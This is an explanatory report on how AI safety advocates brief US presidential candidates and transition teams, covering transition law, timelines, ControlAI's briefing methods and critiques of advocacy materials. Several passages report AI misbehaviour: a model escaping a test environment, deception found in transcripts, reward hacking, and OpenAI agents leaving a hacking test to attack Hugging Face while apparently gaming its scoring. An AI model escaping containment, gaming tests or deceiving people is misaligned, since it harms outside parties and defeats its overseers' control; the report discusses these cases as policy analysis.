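# How AI safety experts brief candidates and incoming administrations on AI risk

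## What does it mean to brief a candidate or a new administration, and when can it be done?

In the United States, people who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence try to reach politicians before they take power. They meet candidates and aides, write memos for incoming officials, draft passages for party programmes and suggest names for government jobs. AI companies do the same, usually with better connections. The work follows the electoral calendar because the people who can approve a proposal change several times between the first rumours of a candidacy and the first months of a presidency.

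Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, planned one such meeting for 20 April 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had invited executives from Microsoft and other technology companies to dinner at his official mansion to discuss how to protect the state from cyberattacks. Earlier that month, the AI company Anthropic had announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Moore also expected AI safety experts and Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, to attend. Over the previous year, he had talked privately with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios published its account just before the dinner, so it covers the guests and agenda but not what anyone said.

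A briefing is a meeting or document that informs a politician or an aide about a subject, often with a request attached. A safety researcher who gets thirty minutes with a governor, for example, might ask for a state rule on testing AI models, or only for the phone number of the aide who will handle AI next year. A pre-election policy group works more slowly, preparing proposals, people or both for a candidate or party before the vote. Both kinds of work aim at the transition, the period between an election and the day the new government takes office, including the planning done beforehand.

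It is hard to tell from outside whether an evening like this changes anything. In September 2026 Moore set out a framework on AI. *Wes Moore links Washington's AI inaction to corruption and dark money* (Curi, 2026) reports that it aims to regulate the developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and to hold companies responsible for releasing dangerous models. By late November he wanted Congress to treat AI oversight as an "emergency" in the first 100 hours of Democratic control. He may owe these views to his dinner guests, or equally to a year of hacking incidents or to voters who had turned against data centres. This is the attribution problem, the difficulty of telling whether a group caused a policy or only recommended what would have happened anyway.

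Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass harm, through misuse or through loss of human control. On misuse, McGuire writes in *The Coming AI Backlash* that current models can guide a person with no training in biology through engineering a dangerous virus. An expert report for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, warned of "irreversible harms" and of AI's growing contribution to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to Semafor's *California governor Gavin Newsom seeks AI guardrails* (2025). Loss of control means that a system acts against the wishes of the people who run it and they cannot stop it. Experts disagree about the size of the risk mainly because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Every estimate depends on judgements about how fast capabilities will grow, whether bad behaviour in a test carries over to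 the world, whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do, and whether companies would stop in time. McGuire, for instance, assumes that capabilities double every four months and concludes that models will be 250 times as capable by the 2028 election, after eight doublings in thirty-two months. Someone who expects growth to slow, or who doubts that the measure tracks danger, will reach a much lower figure from the same data. People in government and industry also disagree. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, claimed in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans, the Pentagon's chief technology officer publicly rejected the claim, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. By the end of that month, OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown, but Huo (2026) notes in *Trump hosts tech executives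 as administration doubles down on AI* that Nvidia and Meta did not support one.

### From the first rumours to election day

The next presidential election is on 7 November 2028, and in late 2026 the field of candidates is still guesswork. PhillyVoice's *Philly named one of three finalists to host 2028 Democratic National Convention* (2026) listed seven possible Democrats, including Moore, Newsom, former vice president Kamala Harris and Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro. At this stage a politician has no campaign policy department, so positions come from the politician and a few aides, who typically also have a state to run or Senate votes to prepare for.

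Access at this point goes through a chief of staff, friends and donors, and party bodies that host governors and lobbyists at the same events. Common Dreams' *Does Swarm of Lobbyists at Governors Summit Help Explain Democrats' Silence* (2025) relays an investigation by the news outlet Sludge into one such event, the Democratic Governors Association's meeting in Phoenix in December 2025. OpenAI and Meta sent lobbyists, and Newsom, Moore and other governors reportedly met with them privately. Days later President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, and the Democratic governors said little. Common Dreams, an advocacy outlet, asks whether the lobbying explains their silence. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. OpenAI's chief lobbyist also sent a private memo to about six possible candidates, according to DCNews' *Nota secretă OpenAI către pretendenții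 la președinția SUA*, a Romanian report of a Politico story.

An outsider can change more now than at any later stage, because the politician has said little in public that a rival could quote back. Some of these politicians also hold power already. Newsom convened a group of experts that included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and the California Governor's Office (2025) presented their report as a way to help develop "workable guardrails". In September 2026 he signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies and for "kill switches" (Boston 25 News, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*). The drawback is wasted effort, since a researcher who briefs all seven people on PhillyVoice's list has briefed at least six who will not be the nominee. Moore has said he is not running (CBS News, *Wes Moore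 forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*).

Once candidates declare, they plan around the primary calendar. Democrats vote first in South Carolina on 22 January 2028, and five more states follow by 29 February, according to Iowa Public Radio's *DNC approves 2028 presidential nominating cycle, leaving Iowa out* (2026). The remaining states usually vote between early March and early June, and Republicans still begin in Iowa, according to the newsletter author smotus in *Democrats throw some uncertainty into the 2028 primaries*. By this stage each serious campaign has a policy director, who decides with the campaign manager which outsiders get a hearing. The candidate is busy with donors and early states. During these months, campaigns want experts to give them an answer to the question a debate moderator will ask, or a proposal that no rival has made. Few campaigns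 will take on a forty-page plan, but a policy director who gets a good answer from an expert in February may still listen to that expert in August.

Democratic rules for 2028 also treat money and advice differently. The Democratic National Committee's *2028 Democratic Primary Process* (2026) requires candidates who want a place in the party's debates to denounce advertising that supports them if it comes from super PACs or a class of non-profit organisations, even if it ran before their candidacy began. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their advertising with them. A donor who cares about AI risk and pays for supportive television advertisements may therefore force the candidate to denounce them publicly. A memo or meeting does not trigger this requirement, though charity and campaign law set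 their own limits.

The party platform comes next. It is the statement of positions that delegates adopt at the national convention. Democrats will hold their convention on 7–10 August 2028 and Republicans will meet in Houston, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats narrow their list of 2028 presidential convention sites* (2026). A committee writes the platform, and the presumptive nominee's staff usually decide anything contentious. Outsiders reach the committee through hearings, written submissions and delegates from friendly organisations, and can normally hope for a sentence or two at most. A platform doesn't bind a president, but the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI (a written instruction to the executive branch that the next president can revoke), and Trump repealed it on his first day back in office.

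By the general election, a campaign treats policy mostly as a source of possible mistakes, while a small, separate team plans for what happens if the candidate wins. The nominee's closest staff guard the nominee's time, and an outsider without fame, money or a product has little chance of getting any. OpenAI had a product, and in June 2024, when Trump was the presumptive Republican nominee, two of its executives showed him Sora, a tool that generated images and video, during a campaign stop in Las Vegas. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the meeting, reports that Trump and one of the executives used it to picture a golf course on the moon. Trump then raised a serious risk, asking what would happen if foreign adversaries used AI to impersonate him. The executives, whose company made the tool, assured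 him that watermarking and similar techniques could minimise the danger.

Between August and November, most experts are better off briefing the planning team. Its members need material, few reporters follow them, and they can still change what the new government does first, though they seldom change what the candidate has promised.

### The seventy-four days

The inauguration takes place on 20 January 2029, seventy-four days after the vote. The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so there will be a new president and a full transition whichever party wins.

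Until the 1960s, each incoming team largely improvised, and its party paid most of the costs. Congress then passed the Presidential Transition Act of 1963, reasoning that a disruption "could produce results detrimental to the safety and well-being of the United States" (quoted in Center for Presidential Transition, 2024). Under the Act, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, gives the incoming team offices, equipment, travel and money for staff. Congress updated the Act four times between 2000 and 2019 (Center for Presidential Transition, 2020) and again in 2022.

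The amendments mostly made help available earlier. Through the 2008–09 transition, nearly all support came after the election, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transition Act* (2024). In 2010 Congress opened it to candidates before the vote. The 2015 amendments added more pre-election help to the Act, and those of 2019 set a deadline for the GSA's agreement with each candidate. The 2022 amendment addressed delays after the election. In 2020 the GSA's head waited until 23 November to recognise Joe Biden as the apparent winner, and his team could not enter the departments until she did. Now, if more than one candidate has not conceded within five days of the election, each of them receives support automatically, according to GSA's *Our role in presidential transitions*.

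Applied to 2028, the deadlines that the Congressional Research Service lists give the following timetable.

| Date | What the law provides |
| --- | --- |
| By 7 November 2027 | The GSA reports on how recent transitions worked |
| Early May 2028 | The president sets up a White House council on the transition; agencies name senior career officials to run their part |
| Within 15 days of nomination | Each major-party nominee receives a list of the posts that a president fills |
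| By 1 September | The GSA and each candidate agree on offices and services |
| By 15 September | Agencies finish succession plans for their senior political posts |
| By 1 October | The White House and each candidate's team agree on access to agency staff, buildings and documents, with an ethics plan |
| 8 November | Target date for security clearances that candidates requested before the vote |
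| 12 November | If two or more candidates have not conceded, each receives support |
| 20 January 2029 | Inauguration |
| 21 March 2029 | The main period of GSA spending on the new team ends |

Major-party nominees qualify for the pre-election help, as does any other candidate the GSA considers a principal contender. In 2024 the GSA planned to begin work with each of them three business days after the candidate's convention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions*. On the same schedule, the Democratic team would start on 15 August 2028. Candidates may also raise private money for transition work, but those who accept the government's help may take no more than $5,000 from any one person or organisation. For the 2024–25 cycle, the White House asked Congress for only about $7.2 million to prepare the incoming team and $1 million for briefings and workshops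 for future appointees.

These deadlines bind the government more tightly than they bind a candidate. In 2024 Trump's team signed the access agreement with the White House in late November, almost two months after the date in the law, and never signed the GSA's agreement. An expert who plans around 1 October may find that the memo's intended readers can't yet enter government buildings.

The first step is to get security clearances, which are required to see classified information. Before the election, each candidate may submit the names of team members who will need clearances, and investigators should finish their checks, as far as possible, by the day after the vote. After the election, the winner submits names for senior national security jobs, down to the rank of under secretary. An AI researcher who was not on a list in September will probably be left out of classified discussions during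 the transition, however much he or she knows about the models.

The president-elect then sends agency review teams, made up of transition staff, into departments to learn their state and prepare the new leadership. The teams read the briefing books that career officials have assembled, interview those officials, and write up what the new secretary must decide and how soon. Biden's transition named roughly 500 people to such teams in 2020, many of them volunteers from universities, think tanks and earlier administrations. For AI risk, the important teams would include those at the Commerce Department and the Pentagon, both of which clashed with Anthropic in 2026 over its models. An outsider can try to join a team or send it a transition memo, a document recommending what a new administration should do in its first days or months on one subject or in one agency. Everyone who joins a team signs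 a code of conduct, and the transition's ethics plan has to address lobbyists, foreign agents and conflicts of interest. These rules matter for anyone who owns shares in an AI company or draws a salary from one.

Meanwhile, other people on the transition are choosing staff. A president fills roughly 4,000 political posts, of which about 1,300 need the Senate's consent. Confirmation takes months for many of them, and in the meantime career officials run much of the government under succession plans from the previous September. Most White House advisers need no confirmation and start work on the afternoon of Inauguration Day. They are therefore often more helpful to someone who wants early action on AI than a cabinet nominee, who spends February preparing for hearings. The personnel staff decide who is considered for posts, working from names that people they trust send them.

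The transition team drafts first-day orders at the same time. An executive order normally passes through the Office of Management and Budget and then the Justice Department, whose lawyers check its form and legality. A president-elect commands neither office before noon on 20 January, so the transition's own lawyers and policy staff write the texts in December and early January. An expert who knows one of them can still get a paragraph added or removed. Revoking an order is the easiest first-day action because it takes only a sentence. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) describes one such revocation, Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order in January 2025. His administration went on to cancel the requirement that developers share safety test results with the federal government. An order that creates such a requirement is harder to draft because it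 needs a legal basis, an agency with the staff to carry it out, and dates.

Nominees and presidents-elect also receive briefings from the government's own intelligence officers. By a custom that Harry Truman began in 1952, the sitting president lets the intelligence agencies brief the main nominees. After the election, the winner also receives a classified summary required by law. According to the Congressional Research Service, it covers specific operational threats to national security, major military or covert operations, and pending decisions on the use of force. The briefers are officials who work from secret material and are not supposed to recommend a policy. An outside expert has no secret material to offer and no right to a meeting, but is free to say what the new president should do. AI could come up in either kind of briefing. A foreign government's plan to steal a model fits the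 classified summary well. A dispute among researchers about whether future systems will stay under human control fits it badly, and the president-elect is more likely to hear about it from people outside government.

The General Services Administration may bring in people who held similar posts in earlier administrations to brief new appointees at their official orientation, along with staff from the Office of Management and Budget, the inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office. An AI expert who once held such a post can therefore brief appointees officially, but one who has never served in government has to go through the transition team.

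### The first hundred days

From 20 January 2029, the president's staff and the departments decide policy. The hundredth day is 29 April. Experts now need meetings with officials, and far more people are asking for those meetings than in November. The president's first orders have usually made the broad choices. Outsiders can still affect how an agency carries out an order, who fills the posts below the top, and what the White House asks of Congress. Congressional committee staff may have more time to listen than anyone in the executive branch. Later shocks can also reopen settled questions, creating what political scientists call a policy window.

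A meeting achieves less once officials have taken a position. In September 2026, well into Trump's second term, Anthropic's Tom Brown spoke with the commerce secretary and the Pentagon's chief technology officer about AI safety. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier that year, and a defence official told The Straits Times that the department's stance on the company "has not changed".

### The British comparison

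In Britain, power usually changes hands overnight, so official preparation has to happen before the vote, in what Whitehall calls access talks. The leader of the opposition writes to the prime minister, who by convention agrees, and senior civil servants then meet shadow ministers without telling the government what they discuss. The prime minister decides when the talks can start. According to the Institute for Government's *Access talks with the civil service*, Gordon Brown allowed contact fifteen months before the 2010 election, whereas Labour got 51 days in 2017. Civil servants may ask what a policy implies but must not give advice about it. Haddon writes in *General election* that the talks are for the opposition to "forewarn the civil service of its plans", so most of the information flows from the politicians to the officials. A shadow minister who wants to know how dangerous AI might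 be has to ask somebody else. Experts can brief that shadow minister for years without anyone's permission, but they have no review teams to brief and no period for writing memos after the result, so a proposal that is not in the party's plans by polling day goes to a minister who has already started work.

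## How is a briefing on AI risk prepared and delivered?

Few people who brief politicians about AI publish their methods, but Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI has. ControlAI is a British non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental work. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) explains how she got meetings with UK parliamentarians and what she said in them. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) extends the advice. A presidential campaign is harder to reach than the sitting lawmakers she briefed and has less time, but the steps are much the same.

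### From the first email to the second meeting

A briefer has to choose between briefing the candidate and briefing someone close to the candidate. Candidates can adopt a position on the spot, but they rarely read anything afterwards. A policy director can read a paper, compare it with rivals' proposals and raise it again a month later, and so is usually the better choice for a proposal with any detail. A donor or trusted friend can reach the candidate directly, but will repeat the argument from memory and can't answer questions about it, so they help most by arranging for the expert to meet the candidate.

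García Martínez began with parliamentarians who were already interested in AI. This was slow, so she tried cold emails, which worked better than she had expected. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and members welcomed a 45-minute briefing on a subject nobody in the office had time to research. She followed up repeatedly with people who did not reply, and reports that none were angry and some thanked her. At the end of each meeting, she asks which colleague might be interested and, if necessary, for an introduction. On a presidential campaign, introductions probably matter more and cold emails less, because there is only one candidate and everyone is writing to the same few aides.

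She opens by quoting the statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". She then hands over the list of signatories, which includes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and lets the politician read the names. If she began with her own claim that AI might cause human extinction, the politician would ask how, and she would have to prove it as a stranger from a campaign group. The signatories agreed only that the risk deserves priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no probability and endorsed no law. Briefers can easily overstate this. On ControlAI's website, for example, *Superintelligent AI* tells visitors that experts see an "extinction risk on par with nuclear war".

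Next, García Martínez presents evidence from experiments by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, along with a newspaper article and a two-minute video. She also brings a poll in which 87 per cent of Britons wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must demonstrate safety first, though she warns that the conversation can shift to bridges themselves. Politicians later have to defend a position in their own words, so she gives them phrases they can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built". The phrase means that engineers train a model on data instead of writing its abilities line by line, so they have a poor understanding of how it works.

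Halfway through one meeting, a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what to do about the problem. ControlAI normally asks politicians to sign a public statement, and she has since tried to bring up this request earlier. British politicians are polite to visitors whatever they think, so she treats a signature, an introduction or an offer to sponsor an event as better evidence of interest than praise. A candidate might show interest by adding a sentence to a speech or naming the person who will handle AI on the transition team.

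She often leaves press cuttings behind, usually because the politician asks to keep them. Any follow-up should have a purpose. ControlAI, for example, later advised on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. But most of its work so far has been introductory. García Martínez held more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026, and 140 of them were first briefings.

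### A volunteer's papers for Congress

*Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) provides two documents for meetings with congressional offices, made with material from ControlAI and PauseAI, another campaign group. The presenter leaves the four-page *AI Safety Briefing* with the office and keeps the one-page *Meeting Cheat Sheet*. The cheat sheet divides a half-hour meeting into two minutes for thanks, five for who is worried about AI, seven for how AI works, eight for solutions, and eight for questions and the presenter's request.

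Torres opens the longer paper with his conclusion. The rest of the first page covers the 2023 statement and its signatories, alarming remarks from company heads, recent incidents and polls. The second page describes what AI can do, and the third describes how models have misbehaved. The requests come on the fourth page, so an aide who reads only the first will learn who is worried but not what the office should do.

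A sceptical aide would probably question the numbers first. On the first page, Torres attributes an estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of civilisational catastrophe to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but by the last page he attributes the same figure to "the CEOs building these systems". On the cheat sheet he wrongly claims that experts disagree only about how large and how near the risk is, and that "even the floor is 10%". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. Torres also compares AI to an aeroplane that nobody would board because it has a 10 per cent chance of crashing, but this would do little to persuade a listener who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand.

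His figures for progress also need more care. He writes that AI's rate of improvement "appears to be doubling" about every four months, and cites both an MIT study and METR, a group that measures what AI models can do. Further down the page, he says instead that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.8 months, while failure rates take 2.4 to 3.2 years to halve. Both figures may be right, but an aide will wonder why only the faster one is in the headline. He also refers first to a "17,000-person study" and later to "17,000+ worker evaluations", which may differ because one worker can make several evaluations.

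Torres introduces the incidents on the third page as behaviour that AI systems developed without instruction or training. In the best-known case, an Anthropic model escaped from a secured test environment. Torres says only that nobody asked it to publish details of the escape, but an aide would also want to know whether the testers had asked it to escape. He also cites a study that found 698 cases of deception or covert action in more than 180,000 transcripts, or about four in a thousand. He reports a fivefold increase over six months, which could partly reflect heavier use of AI.

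The comparisons with other industries are memorable, but "a restaurant owner has more legal obligations than an AI developer" is easy to challenge. State and local inspectors do most of the oversight of American restaurants, whereas Torres's point about AI concerns federal rules. Several states also now have AI safety laws.

Torres makes three requests that differ greatly in scope. He first asks the office to request briefings from the Director of National Intelligence and from ControlAI, which any member of Congress could do immediately. As a precedent, senators held three educational briefings on AI in the summer of 2023, which led to the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate, according to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He also wants the office to direct the defence and homeland security departments to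 prohibit the most dangerous capabilities under existing law. No single member can direct either department, and Torres names no statute, so this request would make more sense in a memo to a president-elect, drafted with a lawyer's help. Finally, he asks the office to support an international treaty enforced by inspectors and control of the AI chip supply.

His cheat sheet cites "64% support" for using national security powers, but the people polled had agreed to a different proposition, that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe. He also calls ControlAI's 140 briefings "congressional", although they were with British parliamentarians. A congressional aide could easily catch this error and might then doubt the rest.

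### Memos, drafts, demonstrations and exercises

A private meeting works well for a first conversation because a politician can ask basic questions without looking foolish. A panel is less comfortable for an advocate because other experts can disagree on the spot. In April 2026, at a House discussion described by Rep. Min's office, the Arizona Republican Eli Crane asked whether the AI race meant "engineering our own destruction". One panellist replied that he didn't think AI would kill us. Hearing that disagreement was arguably more useful to Crane than another private presentation would have been.

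A one-page memo suits an aide who has to explain the matter to someone else, because the aide can pass it on without the author present. It should state the request first, then the reason, then the strongest objection. OpenAI's private memo to possible presidential candidates is an industry example. Politicians' offices write in much the same style. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Sanders's office reduces a bill to short bullet points on what it would ban, how long a pause would last and which new agency would enforce it.

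An expert who drafts a law saves an office weeks of work and has to decide exactly what the rule should cover. ControlAI wrote a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would create criminal offences for developing AI that could neutralise or circumvent the authorities and so cause serious damage to national security. ControlAI's founder, Miotti, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group has also shared a draft with congressional offices of both parties. A draft executive order serves the same purpose for a transition team, and a president can sign it without needing a majority in Congress.

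A sponsor who accepts an outside draft can be attacked over its author's political ties. ControlAI advised on the American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders sponsors. *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, presents that advice as authorship. It quotes a journalist's claim that the bill "was drafted in London" and stresses that one of ControlAI's funders was an early investor in Anthropic. An expert who offers draft text should tell the office who paid for it before an opponent raises the issue.

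A live demonstration helps people who have been unimpressed by the AI they have used. One parliamentary aide told García Martínez that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, brought research teams from 14 universities to a House office building. The center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) reports that Representative Bill Foster and many aides tried tools that designed new viruses, faked voices and misrepresented where drones were. Visitors could judge the fake voices by listening, but they had to trust an expert on whether the viruses would work. The organisers were confident that the event would help motivate Congress to legislate, but offered no evidence that it had changed anyone's mind.

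Demonstrations can convey messages other than risk just as well. *See How Congress Is Actually Learning AI*, from the Congressional App Challenge, a student competition, invites members of Congress to see teenagers' AI apps as a relief from what it calls the "apocalyptic warnings of AI doomers". OpenAI's demonstration of Sora to Trump in 2024 likewise made AI look useful and entertaining.

In a tabletop exercise, an organiser describes a crisis to officials, they decide what to do, and the organiser then tells them the consequences. This is a good way to discover that two agencies each expect the other to act. It takes hours and works best with people who would hold the real jobs, so it suits agencies and transition teams better than candidates. Obama's officials ran one on a pandemic for Trump's incoming team in January 2017. The Center for AI Policy ran one in which directors of American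 emergency call centres practised responding to deepfakes and other AI-generated threats, and announced the results in February 2025. Because the organiser writes the scenario, participants may leave better prepared for a flood of fake emergency calls without having learned how likely one is.

### ControlAI's numbers

ControlAI has briefed more legislators about extinction risk than any other group that publishes figures in comparable detail. Its latest totals, taken from ControlAI's page on Britain and its pages on Canada and the United States, look like this:

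| Country | People briefed | Public supporters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | More than 150 parliamentarians, and the prime minister's office | More than 125 by July 2026 |
| Canada | More than 120 MPs and senators | Members of several parties; ControlAI gives no total |
| United States | More than 100 members of Congress and staff | ControlAI gives no total |
| Germany | More than 100 lawmakers together with Canada, by March 2026 | ControlAI gives no total |

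The German figure comes from *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026), and the British count of supporters comes from *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). The rows don't measure the same thing, since the American one includes staff. By May 2026, ControlAI had met staff from more than 90 congressional offices but only 18 members of Congress, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026).

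By then, about 48.5 per cent of the UK politicians who met the campaign and had not already supported it signed its statement after the meeting, up from the one in three that García Martínez reported a year earlier. lgonza and a co-author found this unusually fast compared with eight other British campaigns. They acknowledge a conflict of interest, since they belong to a group that works with ControlAI and gave it the draft to comment on. The rate is high for a request that includes the word "extinction", but it covers only politicians who had agreed to a meeting, and later signatories could see which colleagues had already signed.

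A signature commits a politician to little. The British statement calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and does not mention a ban. Of the 125 people who had signed it by 5 May, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures and had no vote at Westminster. Most of the others were backbenchers or peers. ControlAI had about one meeting with ministers on AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with at least 530 for AI companies and their allies.

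More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. So far, ControlAI has put superintelligence on Parliament's agenda but has not changed the government's policy.

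Even when legislation moves in ControlAI's direction, the briefings may not be the reason. García Martínez herself points to sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI development as outside causes of parliamentary interest. In the United States, members of both parties introduced a bill to let regulators shut down dangerous AI systems. ControlAI and several other groups supported it, but *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, places the bill after a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company, Hugging Face. That incident would have alarmed Congress without any briefings, though briefings may have influenced how members responded.

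### Choosing what to say

When ControlAI showed its draft statement to MPs and aides, they predicted that nobody would sign anything with "extinction" in it, but more than 100 parliamentarians did. García Martínez concludes that advocates should not give up a central claim because a handful of people dislike it. Experts also have a practical reason to state their worst fear first, because one who fears extinction but talks only about deepfakes will at best get a law on deepfakes. If the politician later learns what the expert thinks, that may end the relationship.

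Nearer harms are easier to campaign on. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A candidate who leads with extinction therefore uses scarce attention on an issue that few voters have raised. Arguments based on recent incidents also depend less on forecasts. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) starts from the attack on Hugging Face and asks for an investigation, which a member could support even if they dismiss the risk of extinction.

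Some experts illustrate the risk with a disaster of intermediate size. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told an audience that included British MPs that there was a serious chance of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, such as the coordinated sabotage of power grids or financial systems. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish report, adds that he called this the best realistic outcome if development continued without regulation. The comparison gives politicians something they can picture, but the odds are Russell's own judgement.

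It is usually better to open a presidential candidate's briefing with an incident that has already happened, then say plainly that some leading researchers fear far worse. This is honest about the larger concern, but the candidate doesn't have to agree about extinction to agree on other points. The approach works less well for ControlAI, because its proposed ban makes little sense to anyone who rejects the larger concern.

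The expert needs to define "superintelligence" whichever opening they choose. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence, and ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" sounded fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* infers that he did not know the term's technical meaning. An official who has followed Trump's order could easily take "ban superintelligence" as a demand to ban all AI.

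A probability is easy to remember but also easy to attack. A candidate who repeats Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent must be ready to explain how Amodei arrived at it without past catastrophes to go by. Explaining how AI could cause harm takes longer, but the listener can examine each step. For example, developers reward a system for results, and it may learn to get the reward in a way they did not intend. As systems improve, these unintended methods may become more harmful and harder to detect. A sceptic can dispute the last step while accepting the others, which makes for a better conversation than arguing over a percentage. If an aide insists on a number, the expert should say whose estimate it is and add that other experts put the risk much lower.

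A single request is easy to remember, and the briefer can tell afterwards whether the politician agreed to it. ControlAI relies on this simplicity. The Future of Life Institute, another AI safety group, has instead given Congress a long list of proposals, including protective equipment against biological weapons, export rules for chips and keeping nuclear launch systems separate from a military command network. A list works well for committee staff, who can pick out whatever falls within their jurisdiction, and it leaves something to discuss if the main proposal fails. It is a poor fit for a candidate, whose campaign may choose the easiest item and announce that it has dealt with AI. The best approach is probably to make one request in the meeting and have alternatives ready for the policy director.

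### A 2026 finding in three sentences

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much the wording matters. Ahmed wrote in July of a single agent that OpenAI had been testing, and added that it had reportedly spent a week outside its test area before OpenAI noticed. In August METR, in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026), found that about 700 agents had joined the attack during a test of hacking skills, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. An expert could tell a candidate:

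> In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when hundreds of them got out of the test area and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI reportedly took about a week to notice. The incident shows that a leading developer failed to keep its own systems inside a test, but it doesn't prove that AI will escape human control for good, since Hugging Face contained the attack.

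A candidate needs wording that will survive a hostile question in a debate, though an advocate would be tempted to use something more dramatic, such as that AI "went rogue". Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience of content creators that one of his had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. The sponsors of three state AI laws come closer to what a candidate needs in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They describe AI agents as "scheming", but they make their largest claim conditional, saying that essential systems are at risk if researchers fail to control their models.

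The three sentences leave out the agents' motives, because saying "they wanted to cheat" would start an argument about whether software can want anything. They also leave out any estimate of how likely a worse attack is, because one incident isn't enough to base one on. They include the awkward fact that OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, because an opponent would find it anyway. A candidate who has already mentioned it can point out that nobody had told the agents to attack a real company.

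## What did groups that wrote programmes for candidates achieve?

Before elections, some policy groups have written a whole programme of government for a candidate. The four best-known American examples were not about AI, but they show how much outsiders can hope to achieve when their candidate wins, and how hard it is to check their later claims.

### Neustadt's memos and Kennedy's task forces

In 1960 Senator Henry Jackson, chairman of the Democratic National Committee, feared that President Eisenhower would propose reorganising the presidency around a few powerful assistants as he left office. He asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked in Truman's White House, for a memo on how a new president should take over. According to the historian and Kennedy aide Arthur Schlesinger, in *Schlesinger on Kennedy and Harvard*, Neustadt finished it by 15 September, and Jackson took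 him to meet John F. Kennedy three days later. Kennedy leafed through the twenty pages, liked them and asked Neustadt to write more, for him alone. Kennedy had already asked the lawyer Clark Clifford to work on the same subject. He told Neustadt not to work with Clifford, because a president with only one set of advisers would be "on their leading strings".

*Memorandum on Organizing the Transition* (Neustadt, 1960) contained very little policy. It listed 18 tasks for the weeks between the election and the inauguration. Neustadt began by attacking talk of "another Hundred Days" like Franklin Roosevelt's in 1933, because Roosevelt had four months to prepare, an adjourned Congress and a crisis everyone could feel. He thought Kennedy's position would be closer to Truman's in 1949, when interest groups had extracted commitments from congressional leaders before the inauguration and the session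 was far advanced before Truman had achieved much. So he advised Kennedy to put off whatever could wait and plan one early message to Congress, which would give everybody a deadline. Working groups would prepare its contents, and a tough aide whom Kennedy trusted would press them to finish. Neustadt also suggested people for several jobs, mostly as examples of the type he had in mind.

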